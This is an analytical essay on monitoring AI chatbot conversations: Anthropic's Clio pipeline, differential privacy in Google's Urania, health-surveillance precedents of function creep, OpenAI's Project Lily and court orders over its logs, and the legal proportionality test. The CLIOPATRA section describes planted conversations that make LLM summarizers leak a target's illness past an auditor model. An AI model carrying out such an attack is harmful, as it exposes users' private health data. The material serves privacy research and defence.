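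1. A small version of Claude reads the conversation and summarizes the request, perhaps as "revise a résumé for a nursing job." Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups nearby summaries into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
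4. A larger version of Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit anything private.
5. Another model audits the descriptions on a five-point privacy scale. It removes those that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization.

Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category like writing and move down to narrower ones. The analyst sees the descriptions and the numbers but not the conversations. The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

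To test accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the correct one of 20 categories, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude's tendency to avoid such material affected both the test conversations and the sorting. This tendency could be a weakness in a system meant to detect harm. Because Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, both tests may also have been easier than real use. The team also checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate.

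The auditing model found private information in about 10 percent of 5,000 real conversations and 1.5 percent of their summaries. Almost all the final cluster descriptions got the best privacy score, and none scored 3 or below. These figures depend on the auditing model's accuracy, which was 98 percent on a test set the team built.

### Clio as a safety tool

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. It once found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and banned them. Clio also found a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. A search for identical text could have missed some of this activity, because conversations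 with the same meaning were worded differently.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its other classifiers. Claude rated how worrying each conversation was, and Anthropic looked for clusters where Claude's ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged résumés, ordinary programming questions about security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. This may be the best use of aggregate analysis for privacy, since correcting a whole class of false flags spares many innocent users from human review without identifying anyone.

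Clio's safety runs omit some of its privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues write that in these runs Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final audit, and that authorized staff can link the results back to individual accounts. The reassuring privacy figures therefore apply only to Clio's use in research. Anthropic's promise to users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations also covers only the study of general usage. In safety work, the protections are instead that few employees can see the results and that, at the time of the paper, Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically on the basis of a cluster alone.

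### Outside studies and an attack

Anthropic (2026) reported in August that it had renamed Clio as Anthropic Insights and used it to let outsiders study Claude. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They received cluster descriptions and totals but not the conversations themselves. When such studies reveal violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety team, so even research on ordinary use can start an investigation.

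Anthropic also warned the researchers that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable." The instructions for describing clusters also slightly favor descriptions of clearly harmful behavior. A safety team that ignored these warnings could mistake the resulting bias for a trend among users.

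Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone in it. They identified no one, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a more successful attack, on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. They mixed artificial medical chats with real ones from a public dataset, then planted conversations designed to make the system reveal a target's illness. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the best version of the attack identified the illness in 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for an educated guess. A more cautious version answered in only 17 percent of cases but was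 always right. Clio's auditor, which the researchers tested separately, did not flag any of the 163 descriptions that had revealed an illness.

Anthropic considers an attack through planted conversations possible but extremely difficult. An outsider would not know which weeks the company would sample or what question it would ask, and the planted conversations would have to survive random selection from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers in the program, or people they know, could have some of this information. Their attack also became less effective at larger scale. In a test with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked against only 2 percent of targets. An attack on the live system therefore seems unlikely to succeed against most users, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on one model to catch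 private information that another leaks.

Aggregate analysis can also estimate how common a kind of misuse is. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found that about 0.002 percent, which would be around five conversations, contained requests that broke its election rules. This suggests that such requests are rare, but an estimate based on so few cases is imprecise, and it does not help anyone find future violations.

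### Differential privacy and Urania

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system publishes. Let M be a procedure that takes a set of conversations and publishes results, with some randomness built in. Let D and D′ be two sets that are identical except that one contains a single additional conversation. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results E,

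Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr stands for probability. ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.04, e^ε is about 1.04, so including someone's conversation can make any result at most about 4 percent more likely, apart from δ. Someone who reads the results can therefore learn almost nothing about whether that conversation was in the data. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is much weaker.

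*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to chatbot conversations at Google. The system groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, adds random noise to each cluster's size, and discards clusters that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. Finally, a model describes each cluster from its most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

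Urania's privacy guarantee, unlike an instruction, holds even if the model makes mistakes, a user tricks it, or Google replaces it with a worse one. The model can choose only from the list, and the noise hides the effect of its five choices. If Clio's summarizer fails to follow its instructions and copies a patient's name, the name can reach the next stage, where only another fallible model can stop it. An instruction that works well today may fail with the next version of the model, and nobody can calculate in advance how often.

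Urania's privacy guarantee removes much of the detail from its descriptions. Without added privacy, the descriptions covered 91 percent of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio found in the same data. Coverage was 72 percent at Urania's loosest setting and 8 percent at its strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the question under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." A model that compared the two kinds of description still chose Urania's in most cases, perhaps because they were broader, but safety teams usually need specific descriptions.

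More data makes the trade-off easier, because the same amount of noise matters less in a larger total. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They kept the total privacy budget for their statistics to at most 0.04 and still described more than 800 clusters, after excluding any with fewer than 50 conversations.

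Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. With an ε of 0.04, the bound for a single conversation is 1.04, but it rises to e², or about 7, for someone who contributed 50 conversations. Differential privacy also limits only what the system's published output reveals. Google still holds the original conversations, so the guarantee doesn't stop an employee with access from reading them or a court from demanding them.

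Even a loose version of Urania helped against the attack on Clio. With Claude models and ε at 25, the cautious attack was right 48 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. With ε at 50, it was right 65 percent of the time, and with one other family of models it was right every time. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "differentially private" without knowing the value of ε.

### From a pattern to a person

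A strong differential privacy guarantee hides an attacker along with everyone else. Suppose a safety team treats some published result as an alarm, and that result appears 1 percent of the time when nobody is planning an attack. If one person then has a single conversation about building a weapon, and ε is 0.04, the chance of an alarm is at most about 1.04 percent plus δ. A better model cannot raise this limit, because an output that reliably revealed the conversation would violate the guarantee.

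Clio's minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect, and removing them for safety runs only partly helps. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse." The anthrax patient who adds 0.25 to a daily total is similarly hard to detect in aggregate data, but public health can rely on an alert doctor to notice that patient. An AI company's nearest equivalent is a classifier that checks each conversation separately, which brings back the intrusion that aggregate analysis was supposed to avoid and risks false flags.

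Aggregate analysis can reduce individual monitoring but can't replace it. It works best for detecting misuse that involves many accounts or conversations, and for finding where the classifiers go wrong. Searching for lone attackers is a different activity, so a company that cites Clio-like privacy protections has to justify that search separately.

The practice of health departments suggests that a company should rule out innocent causes of a dangerous-looking pattern before identifying the people behind it. If questions about nerve agents double in the week after a poisoning makes the news, curiosity explains the rise, and opening the conversations would expose many people for almost no benefit. An innocent explanation is much less likely if 40 new accounts send nearly identical requests about obtaining the ingredients, and the company can't stop the group without knowing which accounts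 belong to it.

A company should also identify users only when its response requires it. It can retrain a classifier or strengthen a model's refusals without knowing who any of the users are. Banning a network requires account numbers but not real names. The company is likely to need more only if it refers someone to the police or tries to stop someone who keeps returning under new accounts. Reviewers can therefore start by reading the conversations that produced the pattern, with account details hidden, and look up a name only if what they read confirms the danger. The other users in the sample should stay anonymous, as other patients do after an alarm at a hospital.

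The health department usually has to ask the hospital to match a record to a patient, so a second institution knows about the request and can question it. Most AI companies lack this protection because the same organization often holds the pattern, the conversations and the account details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes storage under the customer's control, which could restore some of that separation for businesses, but consumers' conversations stay with the company.

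## Abuses of health surveillance and the safeguards that followed

Police and prosecutors have repeatedly obtained information that people gave to protect their own health or other people's. This reuse, called function creep, differs from a leak, in which someone without authority to see the data, such as a hacker or an employee who copies a list, gets hold of it. It also differs from discriminatory enforcement, in which officials use their powers mainly against one group. Each problem needs its own remedy. Encryption can stop a hacker, but it does little against function creep if whoever holds the key agrees to the new use. A ban on new uses doesn't help people whom officials already treat unfairly under the original use.

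### Contact tracing in Singapore and Germany

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones with the app, and later small wearable tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded which other devices had been close by. If a user tested positive, contact tracers could ask for the record. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said that more than 80 percent of the population had adopted TraceTogether, and that it and other digital tools had cut the average contact tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

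The government had assured users that their data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which gives them a general power to demand material for an investigation. The ministers who made the promise had apparently not checked whether an existing law overrode it. According to SCMP's *Coronavirus*, the opposition leader Pritam Singh thought the government had been careless in telling people how it might use their data, but not dishonest or malicious. *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Lim, 2021), a speech by another opposition member, argued that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear about the police power from the start.

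Desmond Tan (2021), a minister of state for home affairs, disclosed when closing the debate on the same bill that the police had used the power once, to investigate a May 2020 murder. They got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. The government lost a good deal of goodwill over that request.

The bill, which parliament passed in February 2021, limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offense, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. An official who used the data for anything else could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. Public agencies had to stop collecting the data once the pandemic ended and delete what they held as soon as practicable. Tan added that only an officer of at least inspector rank could request the data, that the Criminal Investigation Department had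 to approve each request, and that the police would log who opened the data.

Some members asked the government to give the police more access by adding offenses such as molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes, but refused because they were less serious than those in the seven categories. One could argue that data would help solve almost any crime, so a closed list protects people better than a general rule letting the police use data when it would help.

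The effect on public trust is hard to measure. For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (2022), Huang, Tay and colleagues surveyed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. They scored the words respondents used to describe their concerns, and the average was most negative in January 2021, when the police power made the news. But adoption kept rising, and by mid-February more than 90 percent of the older respondents were using TraceTogether. The government had announced in October 2020 that people would need it to enter public venues, so adoption is a poor measure of trust. A later study, *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore*, found that nearly all residents had registered a device but that compliance with requests to upload data was only moderate. Distrust may be part of the reason, though people may also have found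 uploading a nuisance.

Germany's best-known abuse of contact-tracing data happened after the law had banned it. In November 2020, after police in several states had used the paper guest lists that restaurants kept for contact tracing, the federal parliament prohibited using such data for any other purpose. Many venues then replaced paper with Luca, a private app that recorded visits when guests scanned a code. Luca encrypted the records so that nobody could read them unless the venue and the local health office both released them.

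In November 2021 a man had a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted to find witnesses through the Luca contact-tracing app. At their request, the health office acted as if a guest had tested positive, and the restaurant released its records. The police contacted 21 people. When journalists revealed this in January 2022, the prosecutor's office admitted that it had no legal basis for using the data and apologized. Luca was designed so that records could be read only if the health office and the restaurant both used their keys, but this safeguard failed because the health office helped the police and misled the restaurant. Several German states then let their contracts with Luca expire, though distrust was probably not the only reason, since the Omicron variant was by then spreading too fast for contact tracing to be much use.

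### Drug tests in Charleston

In Singapore and Germany, the police asked for data that health workers had already collected, but in Charleston, South Carolina, a public hospital helped gather evidence against its own patients. In 1989 its staff began testing the urine of some pregnant women for cocaine and referring those who tested positive to counseling, but this did not seem to reduce drug use. After a nurse heard that police elsewhere in the state were arresting pregnant women who used cocaine, the hospital's lawyer offered the hospital's help to the local prosecutor.

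The hospital, the police and the prosecutor wrote a policy together. It listed nine grounds for testing a patient, including little or no prenatal care, and set out how staff should handle samples so the results could be used as evidence. At first the police arrested women soon after a positive test, in some cases shortly after they gave birth. From 1990 a woman could avoid arrest by entering treatment, but she could still be arrested if she missed an appointment or tested positive again. The police arrested 30 women, all but one of them Black. Charleston was a case of function creep, and the pattern of arrests also raised a serious suspicion of discriminatory enforcement.

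Ten of the women sued, saying they had come for maternity care and had not agreed to be searched for evidence of a crime. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the tests were unconstitutional unless the patients had given informed consent. The city had relied on the "special needs" doctrine, which sometimes allows the government to search people without a warrant or individual suspicion for a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement, such as testing railway workers for drugs after an accident. The Court rejected this defence because the immediate purpose of the tests was to produce evidence for the police, though it accepted that the ultimate goal may have been to get women into treatment. The city used the threat of arrest to get them to accept that treatment.

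The Court distinguished evidence that medical staff come across during ordinary care, which they may have a duty to report, from evidence they set out to obtain to incriminate a patient. The US Constitution restrains governments rather than private companies, but the distinction is also useful for AI monitoring. A company that scans chats to block dangerous answers and occasionally discovers a planned attack is closer to a doctor providing ordinary care, whereas one that designs its classifiers with the police to produce cases for prosecution is closer to the Charleston hospital.

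The ruling came too late to protect the women. The hospital had dropped the policy in 1994, during a federal civil-rights investigation.

### HIV records and gene sequences

Many US states have made it a crime for people who know they have HIV to expose a partner without telling them. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew, and a health record is often the best evidence. In Missouri, the evidence against Michael Johnson, a college wrestler, included a health department form on which he had acknowledged his diagnosis. A court sentenced him to 30 years in prison in 2015, although an appeals court later overturned the conviction for an unrelated reason. Patients learn from such forms how to protect their partners and what the law requires, but prosecutors can also use the forms to prove that a patient knew about the infection. Someone who never takes a test can't be convicted on that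 kind of evidence.

The dispute over molecular HIV surveillance is about information that most patients do not know the state has. When people enter treatment, doctors usually order a test that reads part of the virus's genetic sequence, to see which drugs will work. Laboratories send the sequences to the health department, which looks for groups of patients whose viruses are nearly identical. HIV mutates quickly, so close matches suggest that the infections are recent and connected. Health workers can then offer testing, treatment and preventive drugs to people in that network. Since 2018 the CDC has required the health departments it funds for HIV surveillance to do this analysis, which they can do without patients' consent.

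Supporters argue that the method can reveal a small outbreak that ordinary case counts would miss. Health departments already hold the sequences, so patients do not need another test. Opponents, including networks of people living with HIV, reply that patients agreed to a test for their own treatment. They also fear that prosecutors will use the sequences to argue that one person infected another.

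Viral sequences cannot prove that one patient infected another. Two patients may have nearly identical viruses because a third person infected both, and the usual analysis doesn't show the direction of transmission. But a jury might still find a genetic match persuasive, and newer sequencing methods can give some evidence of direction. There appears to be no well-documented US case in which prosecutors used sequences from the HIV surveillance system to convict someone. The fear that they could is still reasonable, because prosecutors have used other HIV records and legal protection for surveillance data varies by state.

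In 2022 the US Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS urged the CDC to let health departments adapt or pause the program where the risk of prosecution was high, and to consider informed consent. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices but leave gaps in the data, perhaps among the people most at risk. Firmly banning prosecutors from using the data would keep it complete, but patients would have to trust that the ban would last.

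### Newborn blood in New Jersey

US hospitals send a few drops of newborns' blood to a state laboratory, which tests for rare diseases that are treatable if found early. New Jersey kept the leftover blood for 23 years without asking the parents. In 2021 its state police suspected a man of a 1996 sexual assault. They subpoenaed his child's newborn blood sample, taken about nine years earlier, and analyzed the DNA. The result helped them get a warrant for the father's DNA.

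The practice became public in 2022, when the state's public defender and a news outlet sued for records of similar requests. Parents brought a separate suit in 2023. The next year New Jersey cut the storage period to two years for most samples and restricted police access. Even someone who thinks the police were right to pursue a rapist can object to the method, because the state collected the blood to protect the child's health and then used it against the child's father.

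Function creep can also deprive medical researchers of useful data. Texas kept newborn samples without consent and passed some of them to outside researchers, including a US military project to build a DNA database. After parents sued, the state agreed to destroy about five million samples, including many that researchers might have used with the parents' permission.

### Which safeguards held

Promises without legal force were the weakest safeguard. Singapore's ministers may have been sincere, but the police already had a legal power that overrode their promise. An AI company that promises to use flagged chats only for safety is in the same position, because it cannot exempt itself from a warrant.

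Statutory bans worked better. Germany's ban did not prevent the abuse, but it made the prosecutors' position indefensible once the facts came out. Singapore's law added criminal penalties and withstood immediate pressure to widen the list of crimes, although a later parliament could still have widened it. Outside scrutiny mattered as much as the rules, because a ban depends on someone discovering violations, as journalists did in Mainz and defense lawyers did in New Jersey.

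Keeping health staff separate from the police would have prevented the Charleston policy. Separation worked badly in Mainz because the health office was willing to help the police. It is more reliable if the staff who hold the data have a legal duty to refuse the police and someone outside checks the requests. Logs like those Singapore promised would make the requests easier to check.

Consent protects people only if they know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing something they need. A woman in labor has little choice about going to a hospital, and Singaporeans needed TraceTogether to enter a shop. Consent also works poorly for a system meant to find attackers, because attackers would refuse.

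Deletion is the strongest of these protections, although a court can suspend it. Under the two-year rule, the nine-year-old sample that New Jersey's police tested would already have been destroyed.

### Project Lily

AI companies have already used chats for purposes that many users did not expect. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The ratings are meant to improve the model. Reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and look for faults such as flattery, condescension and emojis, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). They work separately from the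 safety teams that look for threats, so the project is not part of usage monitoring.

OpenAI replied that contractors do not see usernames and that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, noted that OpenAI warns in its own documentation that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when a conversation gives it limited context. Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live, so leaving out the username provides limited protection.

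Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication and afterward pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had found in 2025 that OpenAI did disclose human review for training, and users can opt out of having their chats used to improve the model. But a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations.

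Whether Project Lily counts as function creep depends on whether the original purpose is defined by OpenAI's policy or by what users believed when they typed. The policy listed improving OpenAI's models as a purpose, so by that standard the company used the chats as it had said it would. But users probably didn't expect this use. Their beliefs are the better standard for judging the effect on trust, because people decide what to reveal based on what they believe rather than a policy they haven't read.

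Later that month two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They alleged that OpenAI had misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI had already argued consent in a different privacy suit, saying that the plaintiff had accepted its terms and privacy policy, which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported. That may be a good legal defense, but accepting the terms is weak evidence that users understood their prompts could be disclosed.

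The danger of a biological weapon may justify letting a few trained reviewers read a flagged chat, but it can't justify letting contractors read ordinary chats to make the model less flattering, as in Project Lily. OpenAI needs a separate justification for that, such as users' informed consent. Users who learn that hundreds of people read chats for quality control may also stop believing assurances about the much smaller number who read them for safety.

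### The court orders on ChatGPT logs

OpenAI chose to start Project Lily, but it fought demands for user data in its copyright litigation with The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and worried that OpenAI was deleting it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve even deleted chats. The users were not parties to the case, and most could do nothing about the order. In July, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reported a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a lawsuit could force the company to produce people's most sensitive conversations.

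A second dispute concerned which older conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million but accepted a sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI agreed to remove identifying details, then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that seemed relevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

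OpenAI objected that it would have to give users' data to the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants, and that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The judges accepted that users had a real privacy interest, but considered the safeguards adequate. The sample was a tiny fraction of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the conversations and how they could use them. Conversations that did not reproduce any article could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair-use defense depended partly on how people used ChatGPT in general.

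These orders had limits of the kind that the police in Mainz ignored. The publishers had to argue for access in open court, OpenAI could oppose them, and the recipients could use the data only for the lawsuit. Even so, outsiders could read conversations that users had written for another purpose. The safeguards also depended heavily on removing identifying details, which is difficult in long personal conversations.

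The orders also showed that OpenAI's 30-day rule for deleted chats could not protect them once the court told the company to keep them. Longer storage for safety increases exposure to such demands. If a company keeps flagged chats for up to two years, as Anthropic does, a court can order it to produce them during that time. That includes false alarms, unless the company deletes them as soon as a reviewer clears them.

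## The proportionality test in law and public health ethics

Courts in Canada, Europe and many other places use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. They examine a measure's aim, effectiveness, necessity and balance in sequence, and a measure that fails on any of these is unlawful. According to Schlink's *Proportionality in Constitutional Law* (2012), Prussian administrative courts developed the test in the late nineteenth century to control the police, who had a vague power to do whatever was necessary against dangers to public safety. The courts could not forbid every intrusion, so they required each one to be proportionate. AI companies that reserve the right to monitor any content have a similarly vague power over their users.

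### The four questions

1. Legitimate aim: is the purpose important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Rational connection: does the measure help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure achieve it about as well?
4. Balance: are the benefits large enough to justify the harm to the people affected?

The best-known statement of the test comes from *R v Oakes*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1986. Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, according to LawNow. Canadian drug law required anyone caught with a narcotic to prove that he did not intend to sell it. This reversed the presumption of innocence, so the government had to justify the law. The Court agreed that fighting drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right, but it found no rational connection between the law and that goal, because having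 a small amount of a drug does not suggest an intent to sell it.

Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes how later cases refined the test. The government has the burden of proof and needs good evidence where such evidence exists. It must define its aim precisely, and it can't defend an old measure by inventing a new purpose for it. This rule is useful against function creep. Rational connection has become easy to show, since the measure need only be one that may reasonably help. Necessity is harder to show. The government doesn't have to accept a less effective alternative, but it must show that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner."

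Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) sets similar requirements. Any limit on a right must have a basis in law, be necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect the rights of others. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, a core that no measure may take away. *Limits on Limitations* argues that courts should check this first, because a measure that destroys the essence of a right is disproportionate whatever its benefits.

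### Failing only on balance

Schlink gives the example of a lame man who sits on his porch while a child steals apples from his tree. He shouts, but the child laughs. The man has a gun within reach. Protecting his property is a legitimate aim, and shooting the child would achieve it. Shooting is also necessary, because he has no other way to stop the theft. Only the fourth question, which compares the value of the apples with the child's life, rules it out.

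The Department of Justice Canada knows of only one Supreme Court case, *R v K.R.J.* (2016), in which a law failed on balance alone. Parliament had allowed judges to ban sex offenders from any contact with children under 16, including offenders who committed their crimes before the rule existed. The government had little evidence that applying the ban to past crimes would protect children much better than the older restrictions did, so the Court rejected that application. It upheld a similar ban on internet use because new technology had created risks that the older rules did not cover. On this approach, a measure's benefit is the extra protection it provides, which can be small even when the danger is very serious.

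German courts rely on balancing, the last step of the test, much more than Canadian courts do. In *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, Grimm (2007) observes that most laws that fail the test in Germany fail at balancing, while most that fail in Canada fail at necessity. Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, suspects that Canadian judges do much of their balancing under the heading of necessity because it looks less political there. He prefers to keep the steps separate so that value judgments are visible.

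### The public health version

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions that a health policy should meet before it overrides values such as privacy or liberty. Four of them resemble the legal questions.

| Condition | Requirement | Closest legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The policy will probably protect public health | Rational connection |
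| Proportionality | Its probable benefits outweigh the values it infringes | Balance |
| Necessity | No less troubling strategy would achieve the goal | Necessity |
| Least infringement | The policy intrudes no more than it has to | Necessity |
| Public justification | Officials explain the infringement to the people affected | None |

Childress and colleagues' effectiveness condition is stricter than its legal counterpart because it requires a measure to be likely to help, while a Canadian court accepts one that may help. The difference matters for AI monitoring because the chance of catching an attacker is hard to estimate.

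*Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) argues that listing both conditions is redundant because they are logically equivalent. Childress and colleagues themselves accept that one may follow from the other. Keeping them separate is still useful in practice. A company might satisfy necessity by showing that a person has to read flagged chats, yet fail least infringement by giving that person the user's name and entire history for no good reason.

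Whether a policy meets the five conditions can change as medicine changes. Childress and colleagues concluded that screening everyone for HIV would fail them, while compulsory testing of donated blood would easily pass. Early proposals to require HIV tests for pregnant women failed every condition. The argument for some kind of screening became much stronger once researchers found that the drug zidovudine could stop a mother from infecting her baby.

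Public justification is the largest addition public health ethics makes to the legal test. A court usually hears a government's reasons only after someone sues, and people who don't know about a secret measure can't challenge it. Childress and colleagues want officials to consult the people a policy affects while designing it, and to explain it to them. They allow officials to withhold some information temporarily in rare cases, such as serious national security concerns. By this standard, an AI company could hide the exact signals that trigger a flag, because attackers would exploit them, but it should tell users that it monitors chats and why.

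### Limiting rights in an emergency

The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined. They distinguish ordinary limits on rights from derogation, in which a government suspends some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Even ordinary limits may be used only for their original legal purpose, and people must be able to challenge abuses. A limit justified on public health grounds must specifically aim to prevent disease or injury or to care for the sick.

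Derogation also requires the government to proclaim the emergency and the legislature to review the measures regularly. Each measure must address an actual or imminent danger; an "apprehension of potential danger" isn't enough. The government must restore all rights in full when the emergency ends. The principles also list rights that it can never suspend, including freedom from torture and freedom of thought. OHCHR's *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (2020), guidance from the UN human rights office, restated the requirements of necessity and least intrusion.

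The Siracusa Principles therefore add repeated review and an end date to the four legal questions. Emergency powers seem a poor model for monitoring AI use, because the risk of misuse has no obvious end. A permanent measure should meet the standard for ordinary limits on rights.

### Data retention in the European Union

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the resulting national laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

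The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, even though criminals could avoid the system by communicating anonymously. It also held that the directive left the essence of privacy intact, because companies did not store the content of messages. But the directive failed on necessity. The Court wrote that even an aim as important as fighting terrorism did not by itself make such retention necessary. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to serious crime and those with a professional duty of secrecy, such as lawyers. It did not require a court or other independent body to approve access, and it set no objective limit on how many officials could see the data. The storage period did not depend on how useful the records were, and nothing guaranteed their permanent destruction afterward.

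In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the Court applied this reasoning to national laws and prohibited the general retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime. Governments objected that they can't know in advance whose records they will need. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court allowed governments that face a serious threat to national security, present or foreseeable, to order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review. It also allowed them to use software to search everyone's traffic data for signs of terrorism under similar conditions, but a person must check each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

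The Court has kept this exception narrow. In 2022, in a case brought by Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish jury had convicted of murder partly on phone records, it held that even very serious crime does not count as a threat to national security. It was more lenient about IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In 2024 it ruled that governments may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, even to pursue copyright violations, if companies store them in a way that prevents detailed conclusions about a person's private life.

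These cases are about metadata, while AI companies scan the content of conversations. In the first *Schrems* judgment (2015), which ended an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, the Court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of privacy (discussed in Scarcello, *Preserving the ‘Essence’ of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter*). An EU government that gave its police general access to chatbot conversations would therefore lose in court before the proportionality test was applied.

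### Bulk interception and *Big Brother Watch*

The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate treaty, is more willing to accept mass surveillance. Its most important ruling on the subject, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), followed Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed that the British intelligence agency GCHQ was intercepting internet traffic in bulk. The court held that bulk interception can be lawful but that Britain's version was not.

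The Court divided interception into stages, summarized in 5 Essex Chambers' *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021). The agency first collects and briefly stores the traffic, then filters it with search terms called selectors, such as email addresses. Analysts examine what remains, and the agency keeps or uses the results. The right to privacy applies throughout, but the intrusion grows at each stage, so the Court required "end-to-end safeguards." AI monitoring goes through similar stages when a classifier scans a chat, a reviewer reads it and the company refers the user to the police.

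Britain's system had three fundamental defects. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not list the categories of selectors. Analysts could use a selector linked to a particular person without prior approval inside the agency. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, notes that the system also violated journalists' right to protect their sources, and that Britain had since adopted new rules in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

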